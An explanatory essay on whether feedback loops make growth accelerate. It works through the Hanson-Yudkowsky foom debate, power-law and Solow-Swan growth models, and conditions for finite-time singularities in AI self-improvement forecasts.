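# When growth feedback does not accelerate: diminishing returns, bottlenecks and forecasts of AI-driven growth

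## Feedback loops and the claim that they need not speed growth up

A feedback loop is a chain in which more of one factor leads, through others, to more of the same factor. Economies contain many such loops. For example, some output is invested in machines, which raise output further. A larger population also includes more inventors, whose inventions help feed a larger population. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on a newer loop, in which AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, which then do better research.

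When A helps B and B helps A, growth can speed up, hold steady, or slow year after year even though every link in the loop works. Many people first assume that it must speed up. A few terms and a numerical example show how the other outcomes can happen.

### Growth rates and acceleration

A stock is any quantity that builds up over time, such as machines, ideas or people. Its growth rate is its proportional change per year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. The numbers in the following example are based on Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). A stock of 200 units yields 20 units of output a year. Its owners put a tenth of that output, 2 units, back into the stock, which therefore grows by 1 percent a year and takes about 70 years to double. This is already a feedback loop, but whether growth speeds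 up depends on how much the stock yields once it reaches 400 units.

| Stock | Yearly output | Added to the stock per year | Growth rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 1% | about 70 years |
| 400, if output rises by half | 30 | 3 | 0.75% | about 93 years |
| 400, if output doubles | 40 | 4 | 1% | about 70 years |
| 400, if output quadruples | 80 | 8 | 2% | about 35 years |

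Economists measure the difference between these cases with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. If doubling the stock doubles output, the elasticity is 1. If it quadruples output, the elasticity is 2, and if it raises output by only half, the elasticity is about 0.6.

In the case with 30 units of output, the stock gains 3 units a year instead of 2, but its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.75% because the stock has doubled from 200 to 400. Growth accelerates only if the growth rate rises. Rising yearly additions are not enough, since even a savings account at fixed interest has those. According to Forethought, a loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before it, despite having twice as much to add.

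### The exchange of December 2008

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI able to improve itself would get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. They called this event "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments.

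Yudkowsky relied heavily on what he called recursion, in which an AI that redesigns its own way of thinking also changes the thing doing the redesigning. Hanson did not think this structure alone proved much. On 4 December he compared the argument to a start-up's "hockey stick" sales forecast, which stays low for a long time and then turns sharply upward. He wrote that a founder can always find models with that shape, yet very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Standard growth theory also has many cases in which one kind of growth makes another easier. Better transport lets people trade over a wider area, the wider market supports more specialised trades, and some of those specialists improve transport further. Such loops have run through much of economic history, yet Hanson counted only three large jumps in the growth rate over the whole of it.

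Yudkowsky answered the next day with *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post meant to clarify the word "recursive". Hanson commented that the word could still mean either accelerating growth or a loop of factors that each encourage the next. Under the first meaning, it is an open question whether a given scenario, such as sped-up researchers studying how to speed researchers up, is recursive. Under the second, a recursive scenario may or may not have accelerating growth. He said his earlier point had been that "there exist loops of encouraging growth factors that do not result in accelerating growth".

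Yudkowsky accepted neither definition. By "adding a recursion" he meant replacing y = F(t), where the amount y depends only on elapsed time t, with dy/dt = F(y), where the speed at which y grows depends on its current amount. If F(t) is A·t, y originally rises by the same amount every year, and the substitution gives dy/dt = A·y, which is compound growth at the constant rate A. If F(t) is the exponential e^t, the substitution gives a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The result therefore depends on F, as Yudkowsky himself said. A recursive process can sit in a bottleneck for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded. He added that with sublinear returns the recursive version would be slower than the original, which is not true in general.

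Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that a feedback loop does not by itself guarantee acceleration. They disagreed about AI. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to level off or to accelerate explosively, while Hanson wanted better grounds than an abstract model before he believed in explosive growth.

### Bonds bought once and bonds bought again

Yudkowsky's examples are more useful than his definition because they compare loops of very different strength. In the first, a friend earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After a lecture on compound interest, he buys one ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays him $500 a year, and he spends that too. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. Economists call this a level effect, a lasting increase in an amount that leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged.

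The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. At the same 5 percent interest, his income rises by $5 a year, but the purchases do not depend on what he earns. Yudkowsky tests for feedback by imagining that the friend receives an unexpected $10,000. If he still buys only one $100 bond a year, the money does not change his later earnings, so his earnings do not feed back into his earning power.

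Next he proposes to invest 0.1 percent of everything he earns. This creates a real but extremely weak feedback loop. His income would grow by 0.005 percent a year and take nearly 14,000 years to double. Yudkowsky considers the equation respectable only when the investor holds $100,000 in bonds and reinvests 80 percent of the coupons. The holding then grows by 4 percent a year and doubles in under 18 years.

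That is a huge change compared with a flat salary, and it is what Yudkowsky wanted the parable to show. The friend reinvests $4,000 in the first year and about $7,800 in the eighteenth, but the growth rate stays at 4 percent throughout. Yudkowsky's investor is therefore an example of the loop Hanson had described, in which more leads to more without acceleration.

### Intel's engineers

The second example is Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. Yudkowsky used the term loosely, for growth in computing power generally. Chip engineers already design chips with computers, and he used the windfall test again to judge whether this made Moore's law a strong loop. He guessed that the doubling time would lengthen to 19 months if engineers at the chip maker Intel had only the computers of 1998, and shorten to 17 if someone gave them computers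 from 2018 in sealed boxes. He thought salaries and factories limited the pace of research far more than computing power did.

Yudkowsky then changed one assumption by supposing that the engineers are uploads, human minds copied into software, and that they and the rest of the economy run on the chips the engineers design. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes nine months and the third four and a half. The growth rate itself rises, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 36 months. If the engineers were given chips from six doublings ahead, the pace would rise 64-fold. The model reaches infinity at 36 months, which is called a finite-time singularity and is a sign that the model must fail before then. Yudkowsky said this too, since nobody can do infinite computation in finite time. He called the scenario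 "not the tiniest bit realistic" and meant it only to show how much engineers who run on computers differ from engineers who use them.

A commenter named Jed, who had worked at Intel, soon disputed Yudkowsky's guess about the real company. He replied under *Sustained Strong Recursion* that more computing power does lead to faster progress, probably in something close to a linear relationship. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, engineers use physical simulations to find and fix those paths, and the available computing power limits how good the simulations are. Jed estimated that a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had had no idea that the work relied so heavily on simulation.

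Jed assumed, conservatively, that faster computers would do nothing for the manufacturing process, which sets how many transistors fit on a chip, so the strong link covered design and perhaps little else. He also said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. The engineers' computers had improved enormously, but the harder job had offset the improvement. This is one man's recollection, and the industry's growing workforce makes it harder to interpret. Still, it describes a loop that kept a steady pace despite containing a powerful link. Yudkowsky's windfall test would miss this, because a sudden gift of better machines shows how much they help with today's chip but not how much harder the next one will be.

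Yudkowsky proposed sorting cases by whether extra computing power would speed Intel up "tremendously" or have "only small fractional effects". Hanson replied that he did not know where the line between the two lay, and that even if a very simple model could define it, he did not see how to apply that definition to realistic models. His objection is fair, because the quantity in dispute is an elasticity and neither man had an estimate of it.

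### Engelbart's tools

Hanson had raised the question of strength three weeks earlier, when he opened the debate. He said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Chains of aid can form cycles, and a set of tools may improve together especially fast where the cycles are short and the aid is strong. He wrote that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

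Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools that would help it build better ones. He ran such a team for years, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any group could have pulled ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own ability to improve, it was this one. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He attributed this to the thousands of small insights that most tools need before they work well, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

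Yudkowsky's explanation was that the loop was too weak, which he described using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Applied to inventions, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. He gave the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, which its programmer runs on its own code. The first pass makes it 20 percent faster, and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total rises to 24 percent, then 24.8, and approaches a limit of 25.

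On this account, Engelbart's k was low for two reasons. First, cutting and pasting text saves typing, but most of the work of having ideas is mental, and the mouse does not help with that. A tool that seems to make its user 20 percent more productive may add only 2 percent to the part of the work that leads to new tools. Second, a small team gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work adds half a percent to its speed. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computers made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant, because only gains that people can reinvest in better tools contribute to the feedback loop.

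Yudkowsky's percentages are all illustrations, not measurements of Engelbart's team. His second reason is also consistent with Hanson's explanation, since a tool that needs thousands of insights from elsewhere makes most of its progress through work done outside the loop. The reactor comparison also needs care, because a k above 1 keeps a reaction growing but does not by itself make the growth accelerate. When the physicist Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago first went critical in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, which is a constant growth rate. At 0.9994, the reaction would have faded. For growth to accelerate, k would have to rise or the cycles would have to get shorter.

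On 5 December Hanson pointed out that the Engelbart story did not fit the new definition. If recursion depends on which equation applies, nobody can be "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky's reply turned the question into one of degree. He said that Engelbart had in effect bought bonds with a low coupon, and the interest did not let him buy many more.

### What one has to know about a loop

A loop's effect on growth depends first on whether the return link works every time round, as it does for reinvested coupons but not for a single bond. It also depends on the elasticities, which multiply along the chain. If a 1 percent rise in A lifts B by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in B lifts the effort that goes into A by 0.8 percent, then a 1 percent rise in A raises that effort by 0.4 percent. A larger stock may also make each further 1 percent harder to add, which creates a drag. Loop strength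 is the ratio of the combined elasticity to this drag, and growth accelerates only if that ratio exceeds one. Both the elasticity and the drag can change as the stock grows, so a measurement from one decade may not hold in the next. The effect on growth also depends on how much of the work lies inside the loop.

The time each round of a loop takes also matters, though the 2008 exchange touched on it only through the uploads. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the upload story it does shrink, from 18 months to nine and then to four and a half. If that loop included a step that always took a calendar month, growth could not reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain from each round.

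## How returns to the accumulated stock decide the shape of growth

Economists often describe a loop with a single stock with the equation dy/dt = k·y^p, where y is the stock, dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p measures the returns to the stock. The exponent p is an elasticity, so a stock that is 1 percent larger gains about p percent more each year. In the three cases in the earlier table, p was about 0.6, 1 and 2.

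Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, k·y^(p − 1). If p is below one, the exponent p − 1 is negative, so the growth rate falls as the stock grows. If p is one, y drops out and the growth rate stays at k. If p is above one, the growth rate rises with the stock.

### The equation in numbers

Let k be 0.05 and let the stock start at 1, so that it initially grows by 5 percent a year whatever p is.

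With p = 0.5, the stock y gains 0.05·√y a year. This is easiest to solve by tracking √y. A small rise in y raises √y by that rise divided by 2√y, so √y goes up by 0.025 every year. After 100 years, √y has gone from 1 to 3.5, and the stock is 3.5², or 12.25. By then the stock gains 0.175 a year, three and a half times as much as at the start, but its growth rate has fallen from 5 to 1.4 percent.

With p = 1, the result is ordinary compound growth. The stock doubles every 13.9 years and reaches about 148 after a century.

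With p = 1.5, 1/√y falls by a constant 0.025 a year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero in year 40, when y becomes infinite. The stock is 4 in year 20, 16 in year 30, 64 in year 35 and 1,600 in year 39. Its growth rate rises from 5 percent a year at the start to 200 percent in year 39.

The same method works for every p except one: y^(1 − p) changes by (1 − p)·k a year.

| p | Stock in year 20 | Stock in year 100 | Gain per year in year 100 | Growth rate in year 100 |
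|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.015 | 0.45% |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.83% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 0.175 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 7.4 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite from year 40 | – | – |

The row for p = 0 describes a stock with no feedback, which gains 0.05 every year however large it gets. With any positive p, feedback makes the stock grow faster than this, but growth accelerates only if p is above one. If p is between zero and one, the growth rate falls despite the feedback. If p is negative, a larger stock hinders its own increase, so even the yearly gains shrink.

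A falling growth rate does not have to end in stagnation. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, plotted this family of equations from the same starting values and pointed out that y eventually passes every finite level, even when p is negative. They were objecting to a habit among economists of treating any growth slower than exponential as a halt. They also fitted the formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries since the Second World War. The value of 1 − p, which they call the damping coefficient, ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom (p = 0.83) to 1.43 for Germany (p = −0.43). On the German curve, growth starts at 12.4 percent in 1951 and would fall to about 1.3 percent fifty years later. The fit is close, but it does not establish a fixed law of returns, because Germany's recovery from the war could have produced the same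 curve.

A constant k also depends on somebody choosing to keep reinvesting. In a model economy with a constant population, Groth and colleagues let a planner divide workers between research and production. If the planner cares about future generations as much as the present one, income can keep growing, though at a falling rate. A planner who discounts the future at a constant rate lets growth stop, because further knowledge adds too little to be worth waiting for.

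### Why p = 1 is a knife edge

Steady growth requires p to be exactly one. Economists call such a result a knife edge, because even the slightest change in p eventually produces a different kind of growth. With the same k, the growth rate falls towards zero if p is 0.99, while the calculated stock becomes infinite after 2,000 years if p is 1.01.

When p is close to one, though, its effect on the growth rate can take a long time to show. After the first century, growth is 4.8 percent with p = 0.99 and 5.3 percent with p = 1.01, and few real statistics are accurate enough to distinguish the two. The growth rate depends on y^(p − 1), so the stock must multiply many times over before a small departure from one makes a noticeable difference. If p is 0.98, a tenfold increase in the stock lowers a growth rate of 1.8 percent to only 1.72 percent.

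The example is close to a real one. The economist Charles Jones's survey *Growth and Ideas* shows that American income per person since 1870, plotted on a logarithmic scale, closely follows a straight line with a slope of 1.8 percent a year. He argues that any model that yields growth this steady for ever must contain an equation with an exponent of one, and that models differ mainly in whether they apply it to machines, skills, ideas or population. Critics have called the assumption arbitrary since the 1960s. Jones replies that the same criticism applies to every model of sustained exponential growth, including older ones in which technology improves at a fixed, unexplained rate.

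He proposes testing any candidate by asking whether doubling the stock, with people's choices held constant, would also double its yearly gain. This looks doubtful for skills, since ten hours of study a week might add about as much to a beginner's abilities as to an expert's. It looks reasonable for population, because twice as many people with the same habits will have twice as many children.

An exponent of one is a natural fit for population because exponential growth needs no contact between a population's members. If two separate towns each grow by 2 percent a year, together they also grow by 2 percent. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes this argument from a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Any other exponent implies that the members affect each other. They may compete for land, which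 lowers p below one, or copy each other's inventions, which raises it above one. The three researchers thought people copied more than they competed. They fitted the equation with p above one to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Actual population growth has not followed the curve, and by 2020 it was only about 1 percent a year.

Roodman draws a different lesson from the knife edge than Jones does. A standard growth model essentially never produces steady positive growth if every input responds to output and no growth rate is set from outside the model. Roodman concludes that acceleration is easier to explain than constant growth, and that the steady growth of the last two centuries may be a temporary phase. He also notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while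 income per person stayed on its trend, which is hard to reconcile with explanations that base steady growth on population growth. Groth and colleagues prefer not to require exactly steady growth and allow it to slow gradually.

The numbers above are a reason for some caution about all three positions. A century or two of nearly constant growth is good evidence that something kept the effective exponent close to one over that period, or that several changes offset one another, but it is weak evidence about what happens after another hundredfold increase.

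### Does a loop with sublinear returns lose to no loop at all?

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described recursion as replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he added that "if you get sublinear returns the recursified version will be slower than the original". The equation shows that sublinear returns rule out acceleration. His claim is stronger than that, and a simple case can test it.

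Let F(t) = √t, which is sublinear. The original process reaches 10 in year 100. The version with feedback obeys dy/dt = √y, so √y rises by half a unit a year. If both processes equal 1 in year 1, the version with feedback follows y = (t + 1)²/4, which is roughly t²/4 for large t, and reaches about 2,550 in year 100.

The choice of a square root makes no difference to this outcome. For any power p between zero and one, the original grows like t^p and the loop like t^(1/(1 − p)). The loop's exponent is always above one, so it must win in the long run. Yudkowsky's comment also mentions the logarithm, an even flatter curve, and the result is the same. A loop with dy/dt = log y that starts with 3 units in year 3 has about 480 by year 100, while log t has crept up to 4.6. (The loop has to start above 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero and nothing would happen.)

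The comparison may seem unfair, because F gives an amount in the original and a speed in the loop. Yudkowsky's story about uploaded chip engineers offers a better comparison. There, y is the number of years of thinking the engineers have done, and F(y) is the speed of the chips they have designed by then, where a chip of speed one runs a mind as fast as a brain. Biological engineers do one year of thinking per calendar year, so their chips have speed F(t) in year t. Uploaded engineers think at the speed of their own chips, and they fall behind the biological engineers exactly when y falls behind t.

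Uploads can fall behind biological engineers at first and still overtake them later. Suppose that F(y) = 0.1·√y, so that early chips run minds at a tenth of normal speed, and that both groups have done one year of thinking in year 1. By year 100 the uploads have done only about 35 years of thinking, and their chips are slower than the ones biological engineers would have designed. The gap widens until year 181, when the uploads' chips reach normal speed, and then narrows. The uploads draw level in year 361 and stay ahead after that. With F(y) = √y, which has the same exponent, p = 0.5, but is ten times as fast, they would have been ahead from the beginning.

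The remark holds as long as F stays below one. If F always stays below one, as y/(1 + y) does, the uploads never catch up. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of returns of less than one unit per unit put in, as in a reactor whose k is below 1. But "sublinear" describes how F bends rather than how high it is.

The same post contains a case that goes against the remark. Yudkowsky imagines that chip progress stalls for ten years, so that F is completely flat. Those ten years are measured in the uploads' thinking time, so if their chips already run them 64 times as fast as a brain, the stall lasts about 57 calendar days. Returns during the stall are about as sublinear as they can be, but the loop is still far faster than the original.

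### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, every p above one leads to a finite-time singularity. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can accelerate without one. His main example is dA/dt = A·log A, where A is the stock and log is the natural logarithm.

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so the stock eventually overtakes every exponential. If we multiply the right-hand side by 0.05 and start A at 2.72, where its logarithm is 1, growth starts at 5 percent, as in the earlier examples. The growth rate itself then grows by 5 percent a year. It reaches 37 percent in year 40, when A is about 1,600, and more than 700 percent in year 100, when A has 65 digits. A is still finite then and at every later date.

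The difference lies in how quickly the doubling times shrink. With p = 1.5, the first three doublings take 11.7, 8.3 and 5.9 years. Each takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings takes a finite time, in this case 40 years. With A·log A, the first three are shorter, at 10.5, 6.9 and 5.1 years, but later doubling times shrink much more slowly. The hundredth doubling still takes 72 days and the thousandth about a week, and the total time grows without limit.

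Ord states this as a general test, which he calls the blow-up condition. For any equation dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to grow by a small step is the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding up these times as A goes to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). Provided f stays positive along the way, growth has a singularity only if this integral is finite.

The range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. If A grows at a rate proportional to A·log A, it stays within that range, but at a rate proportional to A·(log A)² it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord describes how a real process could follow the first pattern. If A is the number of researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from each other, then progress is proportional to A·log A. He concedes that the process could leave the range if ideas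 became even slightly harder to find. Jones describes an earlier economic model with this kind of growth, published by Lee in 1988, in which ideas grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of population and population responds to income. Output per person in the model follows a double exponential and never becomes infinite.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

All the equations so far treat feedback as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped produce the next, but real loops take time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. The length of each step is the loop's generation time. Ord thinks that when AI helps build better AI, the generation time ranges from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a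 new way of printing chips.

Suppose that each round adds A² to the stock, A, and takes exactly one year. Starting from 1, the stock grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in year five. From the same start, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year. The version with rounds never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any other rule that adds a finite amount each round, and it remains true if the rounds get shorter, as long as they never get shorter than some minimum.

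A delay alone does not prevent acceleration, however. The stock in this example grows by 100 percent in the first year, 200 percent in the second, 600 percent in the third and 4,200 percent in the fourth. In the fifth year its average doubling time is 34 days, though the loop still takes a year. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is accelerating, but not that it is heading for a singularity, which would require the generation time itself to shrink towards zero.

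It must also shrink fast enough. Ord proves that such a process must meet two conditions to reach a singularity, and that meeting one by a wide margin cannot make up for missing the other.

He names the Zeno condition after the Greek philosopher whose runner repeatedly covers half the remaining distance. The condition requires the generation times to have a finite sum. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on meet it, because together they take one year. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on do not, although they also shrink towards zero. It takes 12,367 of those rounds to fill ten years, and their total keeps growing without limit.

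The boundlessness condition requires the stock to pass every finite level if the rounds continue forever. A stock that gains one unit per round meets this condition, but one that gains half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on does not, because its total gain never exceeds one unit. Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler fails the condition in the same way.

If a stock gains one unit per round and the rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, it becomes infinite after one year, even though the gain per round never increases. By contrast, Ord describes a loop that multiplies the stock by 2 to the power of the stock in every round but has no singularity, because its generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

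The idea behind the Zeno condition is older than the 2008 debate. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered machines that do the research needed to double the speed of machines. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's upload story. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later noticed that the speeds need not double each time. The total time is still finite if speed rises with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times. If speed rises only in proportion to the generation number, the total time grows without limit.

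Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, and he seems right. A floor on the generation time removes the singularity and ends the acceleration, but only after growth has become very fast. Suppose a loop improves its stock by 10 percent per round, and the rounds shorten from a year to a month and then get no shorter. Growth accelerates from 10 percent a year to about 214 percent a year and stays there until the stock runs into some other limit. Ord adds that speed can be dangerous even if the shape of the curve does not change, since a process that ran ten times as fast would pack a decade of progress into every year.

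### What a measured growth curve can reveal

These results limit what we can learn from observing a feedback loop for a finite time. If a stock grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after, its growth is accelerating. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the stock follows a curve proportional to e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the whole future course of f(A) or of the generation times, which no finite stretch of data can show. Ord treats a measured elasticity above one as limited evidence for explosive growth and recommends measuring generation times directly.

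Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the choice of scale, particularly for something like ability, which has no natural unit. In chess, for example, Elo scores are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. The Elo scores of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, so their strength on the underlying scale has grown roughly exponentially. Progress therefore appears to accelerate on the underlying scale but not on the Elo scale.

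A singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Some other changes of scale remove it. For example, a machine's average time between failures might become infinite in a certain year, while its reliability only rises from 99.9 percent to 100 percent.

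## Capital accumulation: a loop that levels off

The simplest loop in economics runs through capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. Capital raises output, people save part of it, and their savings pay for more capital. Robert Solow in the United States and Trevor Swan in Australia each published a model of this loop in 1956, and economists now call it the Solow-Swan model.

The best-known account before then came from Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who assumed that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. If so, a country with workers to spare can double its growth rate by saving twice as much. Solow recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), that this had sounded implausible to him, though he no longer knew exactly why. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), he reasoned that if development were that easy, it would be hard to understand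 why more poor countries had not managed it. His own model, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), kept most of the older assumptions but let firms vary the number of machines per worker.

### Once round the loop

Existing capital and labour determine output. People save a constant share of that output and invest it in new capital. The next period starts with a larger capital stock, and the process repeats.

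If the workforce is constant, we can choose units so that output is Y = K^α, where K is capital and α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. In a competitive economy, α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about one third. α is below one because extra machines have to share the same workers, so a farmer's second tractor helps less than the first.

Suppose α is one third, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, which economists call depreciation.

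| Capital | Output | Saved per year | Worn out per year | Growth rate of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 2.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 16 | 2.52 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −1.9% |

Each doubling of capital doubles depreciation but raises saving by only 26 percent, so depreciation eventually catches up with saving. This happens at any saving rate as long as α is below one. Here it happens when capital reaches 8 and output reaches 2. An economy that starts with more than 8 units of capital shrinks back to that level because its saving does not cover depreciation.

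Without depreciation, this would be the power-law equation from the previous section with p = 1/3, and capital would grow for ever at a falling rate. Depreciation removes a constant proportion of the stock, so it stops the growth.

In Solow's original version, capital per worker levels off because of a growing workforce rather than depreciation. He measured output after subtracting depreciation and let the number of workers grow at a constant rate, n. Capital per worker stops rising once all saving goes into equipping new workers. Total capital and output then grow at the rate n, while output per worker stays the same.

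### More saving, and then no more growth

Suppose people now save 40 percent of output instead of 20. At first they add 0.8 units of capital a year while only 0.4 wear out, so capital grows by 5 percent a year and output by about 1.7 percent. Output growth falls to 0.9 percent after ten years, 0.6 percent after twenty and less than 0.2 percent after fifty. Capital eventually settles at about 22.6 and output at about 2.83.

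This is a level effect: output ends up 41 percent higher and then stops growing. The extra saving immediately cuts consumption from 1.6 to 1.2. Consumption takes about 45 years to return to 1.6 and eventually levels off at 1.7.

Output per worker in rich countries has kept growing. In the model, this growth comes from technology, which improves for reasons outside the loop. If improvements raise the output from a given amount of capital and labour by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year in the long run, because part of the extra output becomes capital. Saving more would still raise the level of output per worker but not its long-run growth rate, so lasting growth needs another source, such as new ideas.

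### Weak loops as multipliers

We can find the size of the level effect by adding up the rounds of the loop. A 1 percent rise in the saving rate eventually raises capital by 1 percent, even if output stays the same. The extra capital raises output by a third of 1 percent, which raises saving and then capital by another third of 1 percent, which raises output by a further ninth of 1 percent. The total rise in output is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 of 1 percent. Doubling the saving rate therefore multiplies output by 2 to the power of one half, or 1.41, which matches the rise from 2 to 2.83.

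If each gain sets off another that is a constant fraction x of the one before, the gains form a geometric series. An initial gain of 1 then produces a total gain of 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x), provided x is below one. The loop multiplies the initial gain by a finite amount and then has no further effect.

Keynesian economists apply the same arithmetic to spending in a recession. Suppose a government spends an extra $100 a year on road repairs, and everyone who receives extra income spends 80 percent of it. The road workers spend $80, the people they buy from spend $64, and so on, until yearly income is $500 higher. If taxes, imports and saving take half of each round instead of a fifth, the total is only $200. The result also depends on having idle workers and factories to meet the extra demand. Without them, the spending would mostly raise prices.

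Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, found a larger multiplier in the goods that firms sell to one another. For example, theft or poor technology in power stations makes electricity expensive, which holds back banking and construction. Dams then become harder to finance and build, which limits the supply of electricity. These intermediate goods make up about half the value of everything firms produce, so x is one half and the multiplier is 2.

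For the capital loop alone, x is one third and the multiplier on a productivity gain is 3/2. Adding the intermediate-goods loop, which has a multiplier of 2, gives 3/2 × 2 = 3. These multipliers apply to percentage changes, so for large changes they become exponents. If productivity doubles, long-run output rises by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, with capital alone, and by 2³, or 8, with intermediate goods as well.

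Jones wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. If differences in investment and similar factors account for a fourfold gap in income, a twofold gap in productivity widens it to 11-fold in a model with capital alone and to 32-fold, close to the gap in the data, when intermediate goods are added. Jones acknowledged that the multiplier might be only a matter of bookkeeping, because statisticians who measure productivity after subtracting purchased inputs would already record the twofold gap as fourfold. He replied that the underlying problems, such as theft, have a definite size. Losing a tenth of every firm's output to theft would lower long-run output by about 15 percent in the model with capital alone and by 27 percent with intermediate goods. This large multiplier applies to the level of income a country reaches, not to its long-run growth rate.

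### The AK model and the exponent of one

In the capital loop, x is the exponent α. As α approaches one, the multiplier and the time the loop takes to settle both grow without limit. In the following table, depreciation is 5 percent throughout. The last column gives the time the ratio of capital to output takes to move halfway to its final value.

| Exponent on capital | Multiplier on a productivity gain | Long-run output if saving doubles | Years to go halfway |
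|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.4 times as high | 21 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 times as high | 35 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 512 times as high | 139 |
| 0.99 | 100 | a 30-digit multiple | 1,386 |
| 1 | no finite value | no limit | – |

The last row is the AK model, named after its equation, Y = A·K, where A is a constant. In this model, doubling capital doubles output, saving and depreciation, so depreciation never catches up with saving. Capital's growth rate is the saving rate times A, minus the depreciation rate.

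If an economy has 8 units of capital and 2 of output, as before, A is one quarter. With a saving rate of 20 percent, output stays constant. If people double their saving rate to 40 percent, output grows by 5 percent a year forever and reaches about 297 after a century. In the Solow-Swan example, the same change raised output to only 2.8 in that time. A permanent rise in saving therefore has a growth effect in this model instead of a level effect.

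An exponent of one is hard to believe for machines, because their share of income is about a third. Advocates of the model therefore define capital more broadly to include human capital, the skills people gain by investing in education and training. If most of what workers earn is a return on that investment, the combined exponent on everything people can accumulate might be close to one.

Permanent steady growth again requires an exponent of exactly one, and Solow wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". In his 1994 example the exponent is 1.05, so a 20 percent rise in capital raises output by just over 21 percent. If people save a tenth of output and the capital stock starts at one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. With a more realistic starting stock of three years' output, it takes about 600.

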